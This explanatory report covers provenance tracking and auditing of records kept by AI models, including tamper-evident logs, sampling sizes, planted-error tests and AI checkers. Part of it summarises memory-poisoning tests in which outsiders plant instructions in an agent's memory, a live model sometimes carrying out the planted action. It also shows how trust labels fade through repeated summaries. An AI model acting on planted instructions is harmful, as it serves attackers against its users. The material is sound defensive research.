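Researchers have begun to extend PROV to AI systems. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) puts prompts, model calls and responses into the same graph as ordinary data. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. GPT-4o chooses the printer's settings layer by layer, so one bad choice can affect every later layer. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the evaluation is preliminary. The evaluation shows that the graph can be used to answer questions such as which input led to a decision, but not whether it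 helps people find more errors.

Such graphs quickly become too large to read, so people may ask a language model about them instead. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), a GPT model turned 20 test questions into database queries. Its average score was 0.06 with a basic prompt and 0.97 once the prompt included examples, a description of the data and guidelines. A GPT model also graded the results, and a second judge, Claude, was somewhat stricter.

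The system still made mistakes in a live demonstration on a chemistry workflow. Asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, it answered 81 instead of 9 because it had also counted the atoms in all the fragments. The models are old, but the risk remains that a system will answer a question about provenance wrongly even when the record is correct.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A graph or log is only as trustworthy as whoever stores it, unless readers can tell when somebody has altered it. The usual tool is a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one letter changes. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint covers the new entry eₙ and the previous fingerprint:

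hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),

where ‖ means "joined to". If someone changes "suggested" to "decided" in entry 41 of 1,000, every fingerprint from the 41st on changes. The last one no longer matches a copy that the client or an accountant kept. Without an outside copy, whoever controls the log can recompute the whole chain and hide the change.

A Merkle log arranges the fingerprints in a tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, until one fingerprint is left at the root. To show that an entry is one of 1,024 entries in the log, its owner supplies 10 fingerprints (log₂ 1,024), and the reader recomputes the root without seeing the rest of the log.

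*MutMem* (2026), which proposes a signed memory system, notes that tamper-evident logs are older than agent memory. *MemMark* (2026) puts an agent's memory decisions in a signed Merkle tree for each session. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* compared monitoring and provenance systems and found no mention of signed or tamper-evident records in their descriptions.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines a Merkle log with derivation links. Each memory includes its content, writer, time, parent entries, trust level, and fingerprints of the source data and of the text the model was given. The writer signs all of this. Deleting a memory adds a marker with a reason and leaves the original fingerprint in the log. The source fingerprint can confirm that a file is the right one, but it can't restore a lost file or show which sentence the memory relied on.

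None of this makes an entry correct when the assistant writes it. The 14 March line would go into the log with a valid signature, and the log would then preserve proof only that the assistant had written it that evening.

In MemLineage's tests, signatures alone stopped only one of three simulated attacks in which outsiders plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory. In that attack, an unregistered writer added the harmful entry. In the other two, the entry had the agent's own valid signature, in one case because the agent had summarised an outsider's text. The system stopped all three attacks when it also used derivation links.

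These were scripted runs. In a smaller test with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage, though the second result is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%. The tests concern attacks, but a summary written in good faith can lose its source in the same way.

The derivation links can fail too. In MemLineage, each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the parent entry influenced the new one, and an entry inherits the worst trust label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold. Suppose an untrusted entry is summarized, then each summary is summarized again, and a model assigns a weight of 0.9 to the first link and 30% less to each later one. The fifth link's weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the fifth summary loses the untrusted label, and the system treats it as trusted.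 Giving full weight to everything the assistant had retrieved kept the label at every length tested, up to five steps.

If the assistant leaves out a parent, the entry can't inherit that parent's warning. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that closes this gap by refusing sensitive actions based on entries without parents. But it would also block one of their four legitimate test tasks, in which a user had stored an instruction directly.

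For a consultant working alone, fingerprints probably matter less than source links, because the main danger is an honest mistake rather than tampering. They become more useful when the person who keeps a record might end up in a dispute with the person who relies on it.

### What drug manufacturers already have to record

Drug makers have worked under similar demands for decades. Inspectors sum them up as ALCOA, which means that records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. If a batch record gives the weight of an ingredient, an inspector should be able to see who weighed it and when, and find the original reading. US rules on electronic records also require time-stamped audit trails, and changes must not hide earlier values.

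The letters correspond fairly well to the fields above. "Attributable" covers the speaker and the writer, "contemporaneous" the times, and "original" the source passage. The 14 March entry is legible, and the assistant wrote it on the day of the conversation. If the software logs its own edits, the entry is also attributable in the narrow sense that the log shows who typed it. The entry still fails because it attributes the decision to the wrong person, an error that a check of logins and timestamps alone would not detect.

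European regulators are now revising these rules with AI in mind. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered the chapter on documentation, an annex on computerised systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. According to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*, the draft chapter calls for accuracy, integrity, availability and legibility in every format, including digital.

The draft of Annex 22 stated that language models should not be used in critical manufacturing applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Companies argued for allowing them during the consultation, and the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the restriction. The agency scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

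Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes Annex 22 as a draft. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the agency aims to send a final version to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026 and that no adoption date has been confirmed. So it is too early to tell whether a drug maker may let an assistant keep critical records, even if every field is filled in.

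### What the extra fields cost

Text takes little storage. At two kilobytes per entry, 1,000 entries a month come to 24 megabytes a year, though recordings of calls take far more. Signing and checking entries also takes little computing time. In MemLineage, signing and storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds.

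When GPT 5.4 edited documents repeatedly, it damaged long ones more than short ones, and eight fields per entry would make the consultant's plan several times longer. It seems safer to keep the fields in a separate store that the assistant can read but not rewrite, and to have a program attach them to each line.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with exact sources. A passage such as "The finance director is off sick, so let's ask about the 14th" puts somebody's health information into a project file. European law often gives people a right to have such data erased, which conflicts with a log that never deletes anything. One compromise is to store the passage separately and keep only its fingerprint in the log. The consultant can then delete the passage, but nobody can check the entry against it after that. The fingerprint should also cover a random value that the consultant deletes with the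 passage. Otherwise, someone could work out a short passage by testing likely versions against the fingerprint.

The rules can also slow work down, depending on how broadly they apply. Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers, that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that refused any action with untrusted text in view allowed none of the 13. A rule that checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient of a transfer, allowed 9 to be completed and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. For the consultant, this favours labelling individual entries over putting a warning on a whole file. As with checking, it makes sense to require a source passage mainly for decisions, payments and promises.

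The most serious drawback is false confidence, because an assistant may generate some of the labels itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the software logged as it ran, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared about its own work, and it ranks the last kind as the weakest. Software can log the time, the writer and the previous version, but it usually can't log the status, because that requires interpreting the conversation. Authority labels worked so well in the tests by Zhan and colleagues partly because the researchers had supplied correct ones. If an assistant wrongly labels 14 March as "decided" and follows a rule that relies on the label, it will book the subcontractor without checking.

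Buyers can't yet compare products on provenance accuracy. The survey found no agreed way to measure it, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether a passage the assistant read but didn't need counts as a source. The survey recommends reporting logged and inferred links separately. A plan could do the same in each entry by marking the time as "logged" and the status as "inferred by the assistant". The consultant would then know to open message 41 before telling anyone that the client had decided.

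## How to audit a record an assistant maintains

Marking a status as "inferred by the assistant" only helps if somebody opens the source. If the assistant writes 1,000 entries a month, the consultant won't open every source. An audit is a planned check of some of the entries, so the consultant has to decide which ones to check and what the result implies for the rest.

### From entry to source, and from source to entry

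Auditors check records in two directions. Tracing entries back to their sources finds inventions and wrong origins. If the consultant looks for the client's message behind the entry "The client has moved the delivery to 14 March", they won't find one. This can't find omissions, because an item the assistant never recorded has no entry to trace. To find those, auditors start from the sources and check that each item was recorded.

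To find omissions, the consultant has to pick a source and look for the entry it should have led to. The email that ordered the school's handouts should have led to a €600 cost under the school, but that entry is missing because the assistant booked the invoice to the retailer.

The list of sources has to come from outside the record, for example from the mailbox, the bank statement and the calendar. If the assistant supplies the list, it may leave out the messages it never filed.

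An auditor should also check the record against the original source, not a summary of it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their census of scribe notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI model compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The model's standard was strict, but anyone who audits an assistant against notes like these will blame the assistant for some of the note-taker's mistakes.

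### How many entries to read

The formula for errors that build up over many entries or edits also gives a sample size. If a share p of the entries is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one wrong entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired confidence, C, gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

The formula holds only if the reader recognises every wrong entry in the sample. A reader who recognises only a share d of them needs a larger sample, calculated by replacing p with p × d.

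| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries to read for 95% confidence | The same, if the reader recognises 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

If 1% or more of a record's entries were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain at least one wrong entry at least 95% of the time. The record may still contain errors even if the sample has none.

The sample also has to be random because errors tend to cluster. If the assistant misfiled one client's invoices in March, a consultant who reads every entry from April will find none of those errors.

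Random samples often miss rare errors. Suppose 5 entries out of 10,000 are wrong. Each has about a 3% chance of being in a sample of 299, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9701⁵, or about 14%. For a 95% chance, the consultant would have to read about 4,500 entries, and would probably still miss some of the five. If one of them is the 14 March decision, that error can do harm even though the overall error rate is low.

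International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers sampling, requires a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, but doesn't set a fixed size. If the auditor can't carry out the planned check on a selected item, or a suitable alternative, the item counts as an error. This rule suits provenance well, so a consultant who can't find an entry's source should count the entry as wrong and not quietly replace it with an easier one.

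### Entries to check every time

The international auditing standards let auditors examine every item, or select particular ones because of their value or risk, as well as take samples. Under AS 2315, a US standard for audits of public companies, auditors should examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one where a single error could exceed the amount they can tolerate.

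For the consultant, three kinds of entry belong on this list:

- **Much reused:** the client's agreed delivery date, a day rate, or the classification that the assistant copies for each new invoice from the designer, however small the first one was.
- **Irreversible:** payments, emails to clients, and bookings that cost money to cancel.
- **High in value:** contracts, large invoices and tax claims.

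Auditors can also sample euros instead of entries, which makes larger entries more likely to be picked. If a quarter's ledger totals €120,000 and the auditor takes every 2,000th euro from a random start, every entry of €2,000 or more gets picked. A €600 invoice has a 30% chance and a €20 taxi ride has a 1% chance. This doesn't work for an entry like "the client decided", which has no amount. The consultant could instead weight such entries by how many later ones depend on them, although no one seems to have tested this.

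### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

The sample size depends on d, the share of errors the reader recognises, and most readers don't know their own d. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screeners, because real weapons are so rare that a screener who never finds one may be either careful or inattentive.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then gives the screener feedback. Based on EU regulation, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few of these images and require them to pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected images.

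That figure may overstate how many real weapons screeners would catch, because a screener can learn to spot the fake images instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the screeners thought 34% looked wrong in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

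Planting can also improve detection, at least in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In an experiment with two target letters, adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that students first looked at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often.

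In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and people got no better at finding the other letter. Likewise, if all the errors planted for a reviewer are wrong amounts, the reviewer may get better at noticing wrong amounts but not wrong speakers. The students' task was simple, and targets were far more common than errors in a good ledger, so the size of the gain probably won't carry over to an audit.

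Realistic planted errors in the consultant's records would resemble the assistant's own mistakes. A colleague could change "suggested" to "decided", swap two speakers, link a claim to the message next to the right one, take a date from an old proposal, or move a cost to another client. The errors should go into a copy of the record, because the assistant might build new entries on them if they were in the live plan.

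Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors and finds 12 real ones, there are probably about 12/0.8 = 15 real errors in total. But catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from 49% to 94%, which puts the total between 13 and 24. Combining results from several tests narrows this range.

Reviewers' own confidence is no substitute, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation with AI-drafted replies showed.

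### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two people who audit the same entries separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the 24 they found are 60% of the total, so

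N = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40,

and four errors remain unseen. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, with a range of roughly 36 to 45 in this case.

The bigger problem is that the estimate assumes an error one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the plan has 20 more entries that credit the client with the assistant's suggestions, and neither reviewer opens the chat. Their lists don't change, so the estimate stays at 40 although the true number is 60. If instead one reviewer mainly checks amounts and the other mainly checks who said what, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

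The shortfall can be large. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues removed facts from clinical notes on 112 consultations and ran two AI checkers on the notes. One flagged notes from 77 consultations and the other from 59, including 52 that the first had also flagged. The formula gives a total of about 87, which would mean that about three consultations were missed by both checkers, but the true number was 28.

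Both checkers nearly always failed to notice when a fact was missing from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note. Because reviewers can share a blind spot like this, the consultant should treat a two-reviewer estimate as a minimum unless the reviewers work in clearly different ways. The consultant should keep looking if the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it is low.

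### What AI checkers find and miss

An AI checker can open sources without tiring, and it can be fairly good at verifying what a record contains. In a test by Chung and colleagues (2026), cited in Fox and colleagues' census, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

AI checkers are much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. For the companion paper, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differed by a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They tested eight versions of a simple checker that read the transcript and the note. The score is the share of pairs in which the checker rated the faulty note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

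For added or altered facts, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. For missing facts, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

Invented sentences are probably easier to catch than omissions because they give the checker something to look up. Telling the checker to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Two versions with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

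These checkers ran on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, to match typical company budgets. Switching reasoning on raised one checker's score for missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67, which is still far below its score for added facts.

Changing the checker's task helped more. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note, as an auditor does when checking from source to entry. Fox and colleagues built two versions. In one, the steps are separate, and the model that lists the facts never sees the note. In the other, a reasoning model does the whole job from a single long prompt.

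| Checker | Flagged among notes with a missing fact | Flagged among complete notes | Cost per note | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 | A score |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and how serious it is |
| One long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

Even the best of these missed almost two thirds of the faulty notes. The version with separate steps also scored only 0.66 at detecting added or altered facts, because an invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list. The long prompt, which includes an instruction to compare in both directions, scored 0.98 on those errors.

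The checkers usually miss a change to a fact that still appears elsewhere in the note, which matters most for provenance. The version with separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the long prompt flagged four. In most of these notes, the surviving mention was under a different heading. If an edit moves 14 March from "Proposals" to "Decisions", a checker that tests only whether the date is in the plan won't detect the move.

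On real scribes' notes, both checkers raised far more flags. They flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22% and 44% of the notes in which the census had found nothing. Some of those extra flags may be correct, since the census used a strict standard. Either way, a user has to set the checker's threshold using their own records.

Flags are also mostly false when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong and a checker performs like the long prompt, it will flag about 4 of the 10 wrong entries and about 61 correct ones. A consultant who opens the sources for all 65 will find about 4 errors, while checking 65 entries at random would find fewer than one on average. But many people would stop opening the sources after the first dozen false alarms.

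Tests of citation checkers found similar limits. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared how well eight models judge whether a cited source supports a claim. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18.4% of the claims supported by their sources. The models' F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect checker, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. These differences were small enough to be chance, so the most expensive model may not check citations any better than the others.

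Finding the right passage is a separate difficulty. In *RefVerifier* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 nano judged 59 of 100 test claims correctly when it was given the relevant passages and 54 when the system had to find them. GPT-5.6 Terra did better than the small models, but the full system, using that model on eight manuscripts, matched claims to the right reference only 86% of the time, so some checks started from the wrong source.

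An ordinary program can do part of the audit more reliably. *ResearchQA* (2026) uses one to check that a quoted passage appears in the cited paper. Exact matching can fail on text extracted from PDFs, while matching by similarity accepts invented quotations on the right topic. The consultant's emails and chats are plain text, so exact matching should work well for them. It would catch an invented quotation, but it would miss a real one attributed to the wrong person unless the program also compares the sender.

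### Checkers that repeat the assistant's mistake

A checker that sees only the record can find contradictions, such as two different delivery dates, and sometimes false statements. When Fox and colleagues gave their best simple checker medical texts without any source, it flagged 51% of the texts in which physicians had labelled an error and 10% of the correct texts.

But a model can recognise those errors from what it knows about medicine. General knowledge gives it no reason to doubt that a client moved a delivery to 14 March. A checker that reads only the plan and the files copied from it therefore has no reason to reject the date.

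A source link doesn't prove that a statement came from that source, so the checker has to open the link. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

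A checker from the same model family as the assistant may read an ambiguous message the same way, even when it can see the original chat. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the assistant gets the origin wrong in 10 of 1,000 entries. A checker that misses 20% of errors, regardless of their cause, would leave about 2 of the 10. But if it shares the misreading that caused 8 of them, it would leave at least those 8. No one seems to have measured how often checkers miss provenance errors because they share the assistant's misreading.

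A checker from a different model family is a better choice, but it isn't fully independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse on missing facts than on added ones (0.68 compared with 0.96 for one of the simple checkers). In the scribe census, where a finding needed two votes, adding a second family made almost no difference. An auditor who wants to find more errors should therefore let either checker send an entry to a person.

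### An audit plan for the consultant

The plan below assumes 1,000 new entries a month, each with a link to its source.

| When | What the consultant does | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Opens the source of every entry on the full-check list, including every decision credited to a client | Financial auditing |
| Monthly | Opens the sources of 59 random entries from the rest | Financial auditing |
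| Monthly | Picks 20 emails, bank payments and calendar items, writes down what each should have led to, then looks for it in the record | Financial auditing. AI checkers that list facts first have been tested on AI scribes' notes |
| Monthly | Runs an exact-match program and an AI checker from another model family, both with access to the sources, and opens whatever either one flags | Tests on AI scribes' notes and on citations |
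| Quarterly | Reviews a copy in which a colleague has planted 10 errors, two of each of the five kinds | Airport screening, and one simulation with AI-drafted messages |
| After an error | Repairs it, finds its cause and looks for similar ones | Financial auditing, and tests on assistants' memory systems |

No one seems to have tested the whole audit on a ledger or project plan that an assistant keeps. The sampling formula should work here too, because it needs only a random sample and a reader who recognises errors. The benefit of planting errors is less certain, because it depends on how people search, and reading a project plan is quite different from looking at an X-ray.

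Checking the 59 entries takes half an hour at 30 seconds each. One clean month shows only that the error rate in the sampled part is probably below 5%, which could still mean dozens of wrong entries. Six clean months, or 354 entries, lower that limit to about 0.85%. If the reviewer test shows that the consultant catches 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.1%. Months can be combined only while the assistant stays the same, so the count restarts after a new model or new instructions.

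The consultant should fix the stopping rule before opening the first entry:

1. If none of the 59 entries has an error, stop for the month.
2. If one does, read 34 more, for 93 in total. If those are clean, stop sampling.
3. If there are two or more errors, give up on the sample and open the source of every entry of the affected kinds since the last clean audit.

The second step gives a bad record another chance to pass. If 5% of its entries are wrong, its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. That seems acceptable for a consultant's files, but someone who keeps extending the sample until the result looks good will eventually pass almost any record.

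After finding an error, the consultant repairs the entry and the records derived from it, then looks for the cause. Because errors cluster, the consultant should also check other entries from the same conversation, the same day and the same client.

Software can help with this search, but its success depends on the memory system. With GPT-5.4, the better tracing method that Deng and colleagues tested found the faulty step in 35 of 40 cases when the assistant searched stored pieces of conversation, but in only 3 of 40 when the assistant kept as much of the conversation as fitted into a fixed window. The method took about a minute per case and required the right answer as input.

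If the assistant writes the correction, the auditor needs to check that against the source too. The auditor then adds that kind of error to the full-check list for the next few months, and the colleague includes it in the next set of planted errors.
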